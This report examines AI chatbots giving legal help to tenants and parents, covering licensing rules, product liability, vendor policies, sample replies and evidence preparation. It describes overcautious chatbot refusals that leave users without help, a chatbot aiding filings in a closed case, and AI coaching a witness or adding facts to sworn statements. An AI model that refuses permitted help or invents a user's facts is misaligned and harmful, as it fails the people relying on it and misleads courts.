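The rules can also forbid useful answers. Telling Dela Torre in general terms about Rule 60(b), and how rarely it works, would have been legal information. Telling her that her own signature page made a good case under the rule was closer to advice. But general information may not help a person much if she doesn't know whether her facts fit the rule. The mother who wants to move to Ohio has the same problem. She can learn that a custody order may restrict a move, but she wants to know what her own order allows.

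If courts decided that such answers always need a licence, AI companies would probably make their chatbots refuse many legal questions. Mark McCreary, a lawyer at Fox Rothschild, told Bayles that this might anger a lot of people. These refusals would also do the most harm to people who can't afford a lawyer, whom the rules are supposed to protect.

### Is it a faulty product?

Kahana argues that courts should treat ChatGPT as a product instead of asking whether it practised law. A product has a design defect if the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm by using a reasonable alternative design. OpenAI could foresee that people would use ChatGPT in court cases, and Kahana thinks it should have built in protections.

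He proposes three:

- hard-coded refusals of tailored legal conclusions, which users can't talk the system out of
- a confidential record of how the system reached each legal answer
- a notice with each answer of what the system doesn't know, such as which court the user is in or what stage the case has reached

The notice is the most useful of these for tenants and parents. ChatGPT helped Dela Torre file repeated motions in a case that a court had already closed. A tool that always checked the stage of the case first might have stopped much earlier. It would also identify tenants who had already missed their deadline to answer.

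The refusals are harder to build than Kahana suggests. Software can reliably block a phrase or a button, but blocking a "tailored legal conclusion" requires a language model or another program to recognise one, and either would make mistakes. Strict refusals would also block correct answers. Telling a tenant the last day to file, based on her county and the date she received her papers, may save her home, but it would be blocked because it is a conclusion about her own case.

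Product liability has an advantage over UPL law because a court can compare one design with another instead of allowing or forbidding everything. Kahana also points out that a maker can't escape liability for a dangerous design by printing a disclaimer. But McCreary expects OpenAI's current usage terms, which restrict legal advice, to protect it from future claims. They disagree about whether a warning is enough when the company knows many users will ignore it.

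Kahana writes that OpenAI changed those terms in October 2024, before Dela Torre's chats, but Nippon dates the change to 29 October 2025, months after most of the events it complains of. If Nippon is right, OpenAI can't argue that Dela Torre was breaking that particular term when she first asked for help.

Kahana acknowledges that no court had applied product liability to a chatbot's legal answers when he wrote. Another obstacle is that product liability law developed mainly around injuries and damaged property, and many states limit such claims when the only loss is money, such as Nippon's legal bills. A tenant who lost her home because of a wrong deadline would have a more sympathetic case, but she would still have to prove that she would have kept the home if she had been given the right deadline.

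### Is it speech or a self-help aid?

AI companies could also argue that a chatbot's answers are speech protected by the First Amendment, or that a chatbot is a modern version of the self-help book. The closest test of the speech argument involves human volunteers and debt collection, not AI or housing.

Upsolve, an American nonprofit, wanted to train non-lawyers to give free advice to New Yorkers sued by debt collectors. Upsolve estimates that 70 to 90% of defendants in these cases lose by default, although many don't owe the money. New York has a one-page form for defendants with boxes to tick, but it includes terms such as "laches", a defence based on unfair delay. Upsolve's volunteers, including John Udo-Okon, a pastor in the Bronx, would ask each person questions from a 12-page guide checked by experts, then tell them which boxes to tick.

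Everyone agreed that this would break New York's UPL rules. Upsolve sued before starting, and in 2022 a judge temporarily stopped the state from enforcing the rules against it. The Second Circuit disagreed in *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025). It accepted that the rules restrict speech when the state applies them to advice, but held that they don't target what people say, so they had to pass only intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for the state to meet. Under that test, the rules must serve an important public interest and must not restrict substantially more speech than necessary.

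Back in the trial court, Judge Kaplan dismissed the case on 6 March (*Memorandum Opinion Granting Motion to Dismiss and Order*, 2026). The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes his reasoning that New York has a "well-established interest" in regulating lawyers' conduct, and that a court can sometimes uphold a law like this without hearing evidence. On 30 March the Supreme Court declined to review the appeals court's decision (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit*, 2026).

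Upsolve has appealed again. In a brief supporting Upsolve, the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, objects that the judge simply accepted the state's claim that the rules were narrow enough. Berry and Greenberg (2026), in *Upsolve v. James*, made the free-speech argument for the Cato Institute in June, saying that New York makes a conversation a crime solely because of its content. The Manhattan Institute's objection seems stronger, since nobody has had to show that these volunteers would do more harm than leaving people to lose by default.

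The most important part of Kaplan's opinion for AI tools may be the principle, taken from earlier cases, that the validity of a rule like this depends on the overall problem it addresses, not on whether one particular speaker is dangerous. In one of those cases, an experienced therapist licensed in another state still had to get a New York licence. A company that proved its chatbot was more accurate than most lawyers might therefore still have no constitutional right to offer it there.

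The case also shows how odd the distinction between information and advice can be. Upsolve could probably publish its guide as a book, with every question and the box for each answer, because New York allows books that explain how to fill in forms. But a volunteer who reads out the same questions and points to the same boxes is engaged in unauthorized practice. A guided interview on a website does what the volunteer does without a person. Neither court had to decide how the rules apply to software, or whether a chatbot's answers are anyone's speech.

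### Tool or adviser?

Judges have already had to choose between these descriptions in disputes over whether the other side or the government may see what someone typed into a chatbot. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that a criminal defendant's chats with Claude were not protected. Claude was not his lawyer, his lawyer hadn't told him to use it, and its privacy policy allowed disclosure to others.

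A federal judge in Michigan ruled that a self-represented woman's ChatGPT material was protected as work product, meaning material that a party prepares for a case. The judge wrote that chatbots are "tools, not persons". Bayles describes a similar ruling in Colorado, where the judge also barred a self-represented litigant from uploading confidential information to a chatbot.

The Stanford Law School post explains that the New York and Michigan rulings are compatible because someone without a lawyer is acting as their own lawyer. The Michigan and Colorado rulings are both consistent with treating a chatbot as a self-help aid. But individual federal judges made these decisions on a different question, and state family courts don't have to follow them, so a parent in a custody dispute shouldn't assume that her chats will stay private.

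### Attempts to change the rules

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, has treated AI lawyers as an advertising problem. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to an online legal service that it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service's answers were as good as a human lawyer's. A final order in February 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and warn past subscribers about the service's limits. The order also bars the company from claiming, without evidence, that the service performs like a human lawyer. FTC orders of this kind normally last twenty years.

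This approach punishes false promises and leaves useful tools alone, but it does not help a tenant who gets a wrong deadline from a chatbot that never claimed to be a lawyer.

When Nippon sued in March 2026, New York legislators were advancing a bill that would go further by stopping chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. The bill would let affected users sue, which makes more sense than leaving enforcement to their opponents. Its effect would depend on what counts as posing. Banning chatbots from calling themselves lawyers would change little, since most already say they are not, but banning any answer that a lawyer might give would affect nearly every tool that tenants and parents use.

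Some courts have tried regulatory sandboxes, in which approved providers may offer services that would normally break the rules, as long as they report complaints and other results to a regulator. Utah's Supreme Court opened one for legal services in 2020 and later extended it to August 2027. A sandbox produces the evidence that was missing in Upsolve's case, because the regulator can see how often people come to harm. But permission from Utah doesn't protect a provider in Illinois, and a small legal aid group can hardly apply in every state.

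In August 2025, the joint AI policy group of the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute published a white paper urging states to modernise their rules on the unauthorised practice of law and make room for AI tools. Its recommendations are not binding. People who work on access to justice disagree about how far to go. Aubrie Souza of the National Center told Bayles that "access to bad legal help isn't really access to justice". Engstrom, like Markovich, would compare an imperfect tool with no help at all, and points out that the opponent is often a bank or a corporate landlord.

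Bar associations have so far concentrated on lawyers' own use of AI. In August 2026, a New York City Bar committee called for a national AI framework in the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. The Model Rules are standards for lawyers, so this wouldn't license a public chatbot. Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, reports that the Florida Bar has proposed an advisory opinion under which AI agents should never negotiate claims, take depositions or do other work that calls for a lawyer's own judgement. The opinion was still a proposal on 3 December 2026, and it wouldn't exempt or license a tool for tenants either.

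For now, a court or legal aid group is probably less likely to break these rules than a technology company. State supreme courts usually regulate legal practice, and a legal aid group has licensed lawyers who can supervise its work. Upsolve's plan would have broken New York's rules partly because no lawyer would have supervised the volunteers. But nobody has established whether a lawyer can supervise a chatbot's answers by approving its documents, or must also review its conversations.

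A state that wanted to give providers more certainty could copy Texas and exempt software that carries a clear warning. That would be cheap and simple, but it would also exempt bad tools that carry the warning. Kahana would instead have independent reviewers certify tools before release, which would protect users better but might cost too much for a small provider. Reviewers would also have to repeat the certification whenever the underlying model changed. A compromise would be to exempt free tools offered by courts and legal aid groups if outsiders regularly audit real conversations, as Duke's students did in Nevada, and the provider publishes and fixes the errors.

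## What should a tool say when a user asks what to do?

A good tool explains what a court paper means, when a reply is due, what the options are and what usually follows from each. It leaves the choice to the user and doesn't predict how the judge will rule. Court clerks already work under similar rules, which are a good starting point for a chatbot but are too vague in some places and too strict in others.

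### What court staff may tell people

Texas Court Help explains that because clerks serve both sides of a case, they must be neutral, recommending nothing to anyone, and impartial, treating everyone the same. According to the New York State Unified Court System's *How the Clerk's Office Can Help*, clerks there can explain the available options but can't suggest one or predict what the court will do.

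Clerks can usually help with deadlines. Staff at Yavapai County Courts in Arizona explain how to work out a due date, and Virginia Courts' *How We Can Help You* offers answers to basic questions about deadlines. Staff in both places won't tell people what words to put in their court papers. Minnesota Judicial Branch's *What Court Staff Can and Cannot Do for You* says staff explain how to fill in domestic abuse and harassment forms but don't advise anyone whether to file a case.

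Court staff in Huntington, Indiana, answer questions that start with "who", "what", "when", "where" or "how", and decline those that start with "should" or "whether". A chatbot could easily misapply this test by answering "How do I beat this eviction?", which calls for a strategy, and declining "Should I bring my lease to the hearing?", which has much the same answer for every tenant.

An article for judges, *No Legal Advice*, argues that clerks can't tell from the words "legal advice" which questions they may answer. For example, it is unclear whether explaining a legal term or pointing a caller to a statute counts. Some courts avoid the problem by allowing very little. One court's *Legal Advice vs. Legal Information Reference Sheet* (2023) lets staff answer "How do I appeal?" by telling the person to fill out the notice of appeal, pay the bond and follow the instructions. It treats anything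 beyond what is in the form as at least close to legal advice.

*May I Help You*, a handbook for California's court clerks, encourages them to suggest a lawyer whenever they are unsure whether a question calls for legal advice. That works at a court counter, where only some questions raise that doubt. Chatbot users include personal facts in almost every message, so a chatbot that did the same would answer very few questions.

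Two other rules are worth copying. Yavapai tells its staff not to answer if they don't know the correct answer. Staff at Cuyahoga County Juvenile Court in Ohio may not discourage people from using the court or encourage them to sue. The court points out that people often can't describe their problem in legal terms. A chatbot that replies only "I can't help with legal matters" may well discourage them.

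Courts and their chatbots have a duty to be neutral. A legal aid group works for its clients and can point out a tenant's possible defences, so its tool can reasonably give a fuller answer than a court's.

### How court staff talk about AI

People also bring AI drafts to the clerk's counter. Alaska's courts first tried to write a guide for the public that sorted uses of AI by traffic-light colours. *When courts meet GenAI* (Butler, 2026) reports that the courts dropped the guide because the same use could be safe in one case and risky in another, and because examples sounded like endorsements. Instead, they decided to train the staff who meet the public.

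The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) has published guidance for these staff, *How to talk to your court users about AI*. It encourages them to:

- welcome questions about AI and ask how the person is using it
- explain that leaving out a fact or changing the wording can change the answer
- point out any court rule on AI, including whether people must disclose that they used it
- direct people to the court's own forms, web pages and chatbots
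- help correct drafts, as far as local rules on legal information allow

Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI Tools, Self-Represented Litigants, and the Future of Access to Justice* describes a poll in which about 39% of organisations had AI guidance for staff, but only about 7% had it for litigants.

A chatbot can follow most of NCSC's advice too. If a tenant pastes in an answer that ChatGPT wrote, a court-help tool can compare it with the court's form, show her what is missing and check whether the court requires her to disclose that she used AI. Stacey Marz of the Alaska courts recommends assuming that a flawed filing is someone's best effort, and a tool should do the same.

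### A tenant with an eviction notice

Suppose a Florida tenant tells a legal aid group's chatbot on Thursday evening that she got an eviction notice on Monday. The chatbot asks whether the paper names a court and has a case number, and she replies that it is headed "Eviction Summons". She then asks three questions.

**"What does it mean?"** A safe reply would be:

> Your landlord has asked a court to make you leave. No judge has decided yet, and this paper is not an order to move out. In Florida you have five days to file a written answer, not counting weekends and legal holidays. You got this paper on Monday, so unless there is a holiday, your last day is this coming Monday. I suggest calling the clerk's office tomorrow morning to confirm the date. If you don't answer, your landlord can ask for a judgment without a hearing.

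This reply gives her the rule, shows how it applies to her dates and names someone who can check it. It should also link to the clerk's page and the answer form.

An overcautious reply would be "I can't interpret legal documents. Please consult a qualified attorney." The Florida tenant has two working days left to respond and may spend both looking for a lawyer without knowing about the deadline. An overreaching reply would be "You have 30 days to respond, and judges usually let tenants catch up on the rent." That deadline is wrong for Florida, and the chatbot has no basis for predicting what her judge will do.

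**"Is it even valid? He spelled my name wrong and never gave me any warning."** A safe reply would be:

> I can't tell you whether the judge will accept these papers. Courts can often correct a misspelt name. A missing written notice may matter more, because Florida landlords generally have to give one before they file a case over unpaid rent. It may have come by post or email, or been left at your door, so those are worth checking. If you want to raise the missing notice, it needs to be in your answer by Monday. By then you must also deposit the rent with the court or ask the judge to set the amount, or you can lose this defence.

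This answer goes further than a New York clerk could, because it picks out which of her two points may help her. A court's own chatbot should probably give every tenant a list of the common defences and let her decide which ones fit. Either version must mention the deposit.

Telling the tenant "Whether a document is valid is a legal question I can't answer" is overcautious because it leaves out the deposit rule, which could decide her case. Telling her "No, it's invalid without a warning, so you can ignore it" is overreaching because the landlord may have sent a notice she never saw. Even if she is right, she may lose by default unless she tells the court.

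**"I'm moving out anyway. Should I just skip the hearing?"** A safe reply would be:

> That is your decision, but moving out doesn't end the case. There may not be a hearing unless you file an answer. If you ignore the case, the judge can rule against you without hearing your side. The eviction may stay on your record, and your landlord may also get a judgment for unpaid rent. If you take part, you can ask for more time to move or try to reach an agreement. If you can't get to the court, you can ask the clerk about attending by phone or video, or about changing the date.

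The reply corrects her belief that there will be a hearing whatever she does. The warning can be strong because the risk of ignoring a case is the same for every tenant.

"I can't advise you on whether to attend" is overcautious. It leaves out what the tenant needs to know to decide, even though it seems to respect her choice. "Yes, skip it. You owe the rent, so there's nothing to gain" overreaches and is wrong, because even a tenant who clearly owes rent can gain something by taking part. "Go, you have a strong case" also overreaches, because the chatbot has heard only her side.

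### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "building or offering AI tools" that give others tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional has appropriate involvement. An earlier version, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license". The new wording makes it clearer that a tenant can ask ChatGPT about her own eviction. But a legal aid group that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's models must involve a lawyer if the chatbot gives tailored legal advice. OpenAI doesn't define "appropriate", so it is unclear whether it is enough for a lawyer to approve the chatbot's documents.

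OpenAI also forbids people to automate high-stakes legal or housing actions, including submissions, without human review. Letting an AI agent file a tenant's answer before anyone has read it would therefore break the policy.

These policies govern how people use the models, not how ChatGPT replies. When rumours spread in 2025 that ChatGPT could no longer give legal advice, OpenAI said the chatbot's behaviour had not changed, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*.

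OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a separate document, the *Model Spec* (2025). The October 2025 version says models should give people information on legal, medical and financial matters, with a short disclaimer, but leave "definitive advice" to licensed professionals. Its examples are medical and financial, but they show the same two mistakes as the replies to the tenant. When a user gets dizzy on standing up, simply stating a diagnosis is wrong, and a good reply explains the likely cause and when to see a doctor. When a user asks whether to buy a company's shares, the mistake is to refuse and offer only generalities. A good reply includes an offer to set out the case for and against.

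On 29 October 2026, OpenAI replaced that version with one organised around five values, including human agency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage saying that a model can raise "overlooked consequences" with users but shouldn't treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as their decision. By that standard, ChatGPT should warn the tenant about a judgment and then let her choose. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, considers the old and new versions similar in practice.

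Anthropic's counterpart is Claude's constitution, which Mowshowitz describes as emphasising character and virtue more than rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more specific about legal help. Advising someone on their legal rights or on what to do in a specific legal matter is high-risk under the policy, as is preparing legal documents for them to sign or file. A qualified person must review such advice before it reaches someone who might rely on it, and the provider must disclose that AI helped produce it. Because the review must come before delivery, the rule seems aimed at people who build tools for others, not at a tenant who asks Claude about her own case.

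Anthropic exempts general information from review if the tool doesn't apply it to the person's circumstances. It also exempts the use of a fixed rule when the model makes no judgement about the individual. Explaining what a summons is and counting five working days therefore probably don't need review, but telling the tenant that a missing warning may help her probably does. This matters for groups such as Legal Aid of North Carolina, whose chatbot was running on Claude in 2025 and replies to users without a person reviewing each answer first.

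### How far should a tool go?

The main reason for restraint is that court procedure varies locally and most users can't check the answer. The Cyberjustice Laboratory points out that two divisions in the same courthouse may handle identical filings differently. A general-purpose chatbot may leave out a step, and Butler notes that people without legal experience may not recognise what is missing. Canada's Action Committee on Modernizing Court Operations advises court users in *Artificial Intelligence* that a tool developed for them with legal experts will be more reliable than a general one. That is plausible for local procedure, but the committee cites no tests of it.

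The main reason to give substantive help is that most users have no lawyer. Cyberjustice Laboratory points out that many would otherwise rely on Reddit or a relative. Many tenants never respond to their eviction case, so a reply that gets more of them to file an answer could do a great deal of good. Refusals can also look safer than they are, because a provider that counts only wrong answers won't notice a tenant who gives up after a refusal and loses by default.

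A tool should give more specific answers when someone can check them in time. A clerk can confirm a deadline by phone, and the tool can link to the rule it used, but nobody can confirm beforehand whether a judge will find mould serious enough to reduce the rent. A tool should therefore be specific about deadlines, forms and consequences, and more cautious about which argument to make. If it can't tell which of two deadlines applies, it should explain the doubt and give the earlier one, because a tenant loses very little by answering two days early but may lose her home by answering two days late.

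### Disclaimers and referrals

A general disclaimer helps the provider more than it helps the user. Bloomberg Government describes disclaimers about legal advice as one way that AI companies shift liability to users. ChatGPT shows the same standard reminder to check important facts whether a tenant asks about a recipe or her filing deadline.

Angela Tripp of the Legal Services Corporation warns that AI tools are so clear and confident that people may rely on them too much. This is an expert's opinion, not a measurement, but it is a good reason to put warnings inside the answer. "Call the clerk tomorrow to confirm Monday's date" is more useful than "AI can make mistakes" because the user learns which fact might be wrong, who can check it and when to call.

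Referrals should be just as specific. A court-help tool should name the right office, give the office's opening hours and say whom it can help. The tool should also give the user a short summary for the call, with the case number, the date the papers arrived, the deadline and the main question. A user who gets only ten minutes with a lawyer can then spend them on the problem.

Providers can test warnings by showing half of their users a general disclaimer and the other half a specific warning, then comparing how many in each group confirm their deadline. To test referrals, a legal aid office would have to record how many people called, how many got through and how many got help, because counting clicks isn't enough. If most callers reach a full waiting list, the tool should explain more itself instead of relying on the referral.

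### When to bring in a person

Some problems need help from a person even when the tool can answer the question. The tool should still give the urgent information first, because that person may not be available right away.

| Situation | Why a person should help | What the tool should say immediately |
|---|---|---|
| A deadline is only days away | There is little time to fix a mistake | The date, the right form, how to file it and the clerk's number |
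| The other parent has taken a child or won't return one | The right step depends on any custody order, and taking the child back could break it | Find the latest order, ask the court about an emergency hearing, and call the police if the child is in danger |
| There is an earlier settlement, judgment or order | It may have ended the case, or the user may still have to obey it | Keep following it unless a judge changes it, and ask a lawyer soon whether it is possible to challenge it |
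| The user may face a criminal charge | Anything the user writes or says could become evidence | Don't describe what happened in the chat, and contact a criminal defence lawyer or the public defender |

Poor defendants have a right to a lawyer in criminal cases, so a referral to a lawyer is more likely to lead to help in a criminal case than in an eviction case. Emergencies involving violence need a faster response than either kind of case.

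Users often leave out the fact that matters most. A man who asks how to word an apology to his former wife may not mention that a protective order forbids him to contact her. A court-help tool can ask everyone a few questions before the conversation starts, such as whether a judge has made an order and whether the police are involved. The software should then show the right contact details every time, without relying on the language model to detect the danger.

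### When a case is closed or weak

A tool that doesn't predict results can still show a user where their case is weak. It can explain what the law requires, point out what is missing from the user's account and ask whether they have anything to add.

Suppose a father wants to change a final custody order because his former partner returned the children 40 minutes late on three Sundays. A tool could reply: "To change a final order, you usually have to show that circumstances have changed substantially. Three late returns may well not be enough. Has anything else changed since the order, such as where the children live or how they are doing at school?" This is more useful than "every case is different", and it doesn't rest on an invented number, as "you have a 10% chance" would.

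A closed case calls for even plainer language. Suppose a tenant signed an agreement in the courthouse hallway to leave by the end of the month, and the judge approved it. She now thinks she gave in too easily and asks for a motion to reopen the case. The tool could reply:

> The judge approved your agreement, so your case is probably over. Courts reopen cases for only a few reasons, and changing your mind isn't normally one of them. It may be different if someone lied to you about what you were signing. If that happened, it would be best to call legal aid tomorrow, because you may not have long to ask the court to reopen the case. Until a judge changes the order, you still have to leave by the end of the month.

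The tool shouldn't draft the motion just because the tenant asks again. If she remembers that the landlord's lawyer told her the paper only postponed the hearing, the tool should help her explain this new fact to legal aid. If she says only that the answer is unfair, the tool can acknowledge her disappointment but should give the same answer.

The same applies when a user uploads a discouraging letter from their own lawyer, as Graciela Dela Torre did before the filings that led Nippon to sue OpenAI. Anthropic's exemptions cover explaining advice that a qualified person has given, as long as the model adds no high-risk recommendation. The tool can explain the letter in plain words and help the user write questions for the lawyer, such as "Is there any deadline for challenging the settlement?", but it shouldn't guess at the lawyer's motives. A user who still doubts the lawyer can ask another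 lawyer for a second opinion.

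## How should a tool help a user prepare evidence?

A tool can safely sort a user's evidence, point out what is missing and explain how to present it. It shouldn't change what the evidence shows or what the user remembers, but AI can easily do either by accident. A language model asked to tidy up a tenant's account may add a date she never gave, and an image program asked to sharpen her photo may add mould that was never on the wall.

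### Start with the user's own account

The tool should start by asking the user to type or dictate what happened, in any order and with any spelling. It should save this first account unchanged, with the date.

Doughty Street Chambers' *The Dangers of Using AI to Assist with Witness Statements* describes an English case about what should happen to a dead person's body, in which neither side had a lawyer. The defendant and his former wife said they had written the first drafts of their statements themselves and used ChatGPT only for grammar, spelling and presentation. The judge never received those drafts and couldn't be sure that the final statements were in the witnesses' own words, so he treated their evidence cautiously. He was also concerned that both statements called ChatGPT a "digital assistant", which he thought might be an attempt to obscure what they had used.

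Proctor's *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial* (2026), written for Australian lawyers, recommends keeping the first draft for this reason. It also cites a 2024 experiment by Chan and colleagues in which chatbots amplified false memories in witness interviews. Some of the chatbots' questions were deliberately misleading, so a careful tool should do less harm. Still, a user should write down what they remember before they see a timeline or a list of what the law requires.

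The tool should also warn users about what not to upload. The NSW Land and Environment Court's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* bans entering certain material into generative AI programs, including documents produced under a subpoena. A parent may face a similar restriction if the court has sent them a confidential report about their child.

### List what must be proved

The next step is to list what the user has to prove and match each point to a source. Suppose a tenant stopped paying rent because the heating failed. The law varies by state, but a list for her might look like this:

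| What she may have to show | Possible evidence | A question the tool could ask |
|---|---|---|
| The heating didn't work | Photos of the thermostat, a neighbour who was there | How did you find out it wasn't working? |
| The landlord knew | Texts, emails, repair requests | How did the landlord find out? |
| The landlord had time to fix it | Dates of messages and visits | What happened after that? |
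| She didn't cause the problem | Her own testimony, a repair worker who can testify | What do you know about why it failed? |

The tool should take the list of what the user must prove from approved material for her court, because a wrong list would send her looking for the wrong evidence. It can then match her files to each point and leave a blank where she has nothing. It should also explain that her own testimony is evidence, since many people think they can't prove anything without a document.

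The questions in the table are open because a leading question, such as "You told him in writing, didn't you?", suggests an answer that an honest but unsure tenant may come to believe. But a tool can't rely only on what the user happens to mention, especially in a protective-order case, where the judge may not ask about anything outside the petition. Asking "Were there any other times when he hurt or frightened you?" prompts the user's memory without suggesting what happened.

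The tool should include messages that hurt the user's case. The other side probably has them too, and it is better for the user to prepare an explanation before they come up in court.

### Save the original files

A photo that someone sends through a messaging app often loses quality and the hidden data on when the phone took it. A screenshot of a photo is a new file with a new date. The tool should therefore tell the user to:

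- keep the phone and the original messages, and turn off automatic deletion
- copy photos and recordings as files, without editing or renaming the originals
- keep a second copy somewhere else
- crop, label or highlight only copies

The tool should work only on copies of the user's evidence. If an abusive partner can see the user's phone or shared cloud account, the user first needs a safe place to keep the copies.

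The tool needs to check where everyone in a conversation will be before suggesting that someone record it. American federal law generally lets people record conversations they take part in, but about a dozen states, including Florida and California, generally require everyone in a private conversation to agree. Hiding a recorder in a child's bag to capture what the other parent says at home is riskier, because the person recording isn't part of the conversation. An illegal recording can lead to criminal charges, and the judge may refuse to hear it. The same laws can apply to an AI app that records calls to take notes.

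### Export whole conversations

A few selected messages can look misleading even if every one is real. For example, "I'm not giving them back" reads differently if the message before it was "Can you return the library books?" The user should save the whole conversation for the relevant period, including their own replies.

Each page of messages should show the full date and the other person's number. Phones often display "Yesterday" instead of a date, and the name at the top is only what the user typed into their contacts. Some apps can export a whole conversation as a text file, which is easy to search but also easy to edit, so the user still needs the messages on the phone. If the app can't export the conversation, the user can take screenshots that overlap by a message or two to show that nothing is missing.

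In an English rape trial, the defence questioned the complainant's account of where they had been that evening, and the complainant went home and took screenshots from their cloud storage to prove it. The defence then asked for a copy of the whole phone, and the judge ordered one. According to the Court of Appeal's *R v FGD* (2026), the court heard that the reasons for the order included concern about the police investigation and the "last-minute production of apparently piecemeal selections". Family and housing judges have different powers, but they may also be suspicious of screenshots that first appear during the hearing.

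The tool can check that the dates are in order, flag gaps and find messages about a topic. It shouldn't delete messages from the full copy because they seem irrelevant. A court may not want 400 pages, so the user can file the important ones and bring the rest.

### Show that messages and photos are genuine

A user can often authenticate messages just by testifying about whose number it is and how they know. The content can also help show who wrote them. For example, a landlord is more likely to have written the texts if they mention a leak that only he and the tenant knew about, or if he turned up at the time they gave.

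Someone who saw the scene can testify that a photo shows it accurately, even if someone else took the photo. A close-up of a bruise is more useful with a second photo that shows whose arm it is.

A tool can ask for these details one at a time and put them together:

> Exhibit B is five screenshots that I took on 3 December 2025. They show all the text messages between me and my landlord from 28 November to 2 December. I know the number is his because he gave it to me when I moved in, and I have called him on that number.

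A tool must not offer a sworn statement about screenshots as a ready-made paragraph with only the name and number left blank, because a user in a hurry might swear that the screenshots show "all the text messages" without having checked.

### Build a timeline and label the exhibits

Each entry in a timeline needs a date, an event and a source. The tool can sort the entries and point out conflicts, such as a repair visit dated 4 December in a text message and 6 December in the user's notes. It should ask the user about a conflict instead of choosing the more likely date. If an entry has no firm date, the tool should keep it approximate, such as "late November".

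A user may start to remember a tool's neat timeline instead of the events. Reed Smith's *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* warns that chronologies written by AI can change how people remember or present their account. A tool can reduce this risk by marking whether each entry comes from the user's memory or from a document.

Exhibits are the documents, photos and recordings that a party gives the court. Labelling them is mostly mechanical, so it suits software. The tool can number the pages, apply the court's rules on labels and file types, and check that "Exhibit C" in the declaration still refers to the right document after the user adds another. It can also remind the user to hide bank account numbers and children's names where the court requires it. Exhibit descriptions should be neutral, such as "Texts with landlord, 28 November to 2 December" rather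 than "Proof that landlord lied", which is an argument and may annoy the judge.

### Organising, rewording and adding

The declaration is where a tool can do the most damage, because the user swears that it is true. Suppose the tenant's first account includes "heat quit around thanksgiving, i told him, he never did anything". The tool can treat her words in three ways:

| | Result | Effect |
|---|---|---|
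| Organising | The sentence goes under "Heating", next to her texts to the landlord | Her words stay the same |
| Rewording | "The heat stopped working around Thanksgiving. I told my landlord, but he never did anything." | The wording changes, but the facts don't |
| Adding | "On 27 November 2025 the heating failed. I notified my landlord in writing and he refused to repair it." | She swears to three things she never said |

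Thanksgiving fell on 27 November in 2025, but she said "around Thanksgiving", which could mean any day that week. If the landlord's records show that the heating worked on the 27th and failed on the 29th, his lawyer can ask why she swore to the wrong date. The other additions are just as risky, because she may have told the landlord on the stairs, and he may have forgotten the repair rather than refused to do it.

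A better tool would ask the user whether anything shows when the heating failed. She might find a text she sent on 30 November that reads "heat's been out since yesterday". She could then attach the text and write that she sent it on 30 November. If she still doesn't remember the exact day, the declaration should keep "around Thanksgiving".

Correcting spelling and grammar is usually harmless, but rewording can strengthen or weaken an account. In a protective-order case, changing "I was scared" to "I feared for my life" strengthens it. Changing "he put his hands round my neck" to "we had a physical altercation" weakens it badly, because the judge no longer learns who did what. Threats should stay exactly as the user remembers them, including the swearing. If the user remembers only roughly what was said, the declaration should make that clear instead of using quotation marks.

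Ordinary software can compare the draft with the user's first account and documents, and highlight every date, number, name and quotation that appears only in the draft. It can't reliably tell that changing "never did anything" to "refused" makes a stronger claim, so the tool should show each original sentence beside the new version and ask the user to accept, change or reject it. The user should read the finished declaration aloud before signing, and the tool should never sign it for them. These steps don't address deliberate fabrication, which needs a different response.

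### Prepare to answer questions

English courts allow familiarisation, which means explaining to a witness how a hearing works, but not coaching, which means rehearsing the witness's answers or shaping what they say.

The complainant in *R v FGD* had used AI to prepare for court. Their phone contained a summary of their account and 24 questions a defence lawyer was likely to ask, with suggested answers. The AI had offered to show "how strong and consistent your account actually is". The trial judge stopped the case because he thought a fair trial had become impossible. The Court of Appeal agreed that the preparation was coaching but ordered a new trial. It pointed out that the jury could see everything the AI had written (coaching by a person usually leaves no such record) and that the complainant had given their main evidence years earlier, in a recorded police interview.

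This was a criminal case, but Slaughter and May's *AI as witness coach* explains that the ban on coaching also covers civil cases. The court wanted witnesses "firmly discouraged" from using AI to prepare their evidence at all. American practice is looser, and lawyers there routinely rehearse testimony with their witnesses, though they may not encourage them to say anything false.

In either country, a tool can explain who speaks first, what an objection is, and that "I don't know" and "I don't remember" are proper answers if they are true. It can also help the user write questions for the other side's witnesses, since the user will have to question them without a lawyer. Where the rules allow practice questions about the user's own evidence, the tool should ask them without suggesting answers. If an answer doesn't match the declaration, the tool can ask the user to recheck the documents,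 because the declaration may need correcting.

The user should put the tool away before testifying. In March 2026, an English judge rejected all of a man's evidence in a business case, including his written statement. He had received live coaching through smart glasses during cross-examination, according to Bristows' *Witness Coaching 2.0* (2026).

Users should also know that practice sessions leave a record. *Chat GPT prompts* (2025), a post on the family barrister's blog Pink Tape, mentions English family proceedings in which someone's ChatGPT prompts were used as evidence, much as internet searches are.

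### Summaries of long conversations

A separated couple may have exchanged thousands of messages. An AI summary can help a parent find the ones about a child being returned late, but it may misread a joke, attribute a message to the wrong person or treat "you're always late" as evidence of repeated lateness. It may also leave out the parent's own insults, especially if the parent asked for "everything she did wrong".

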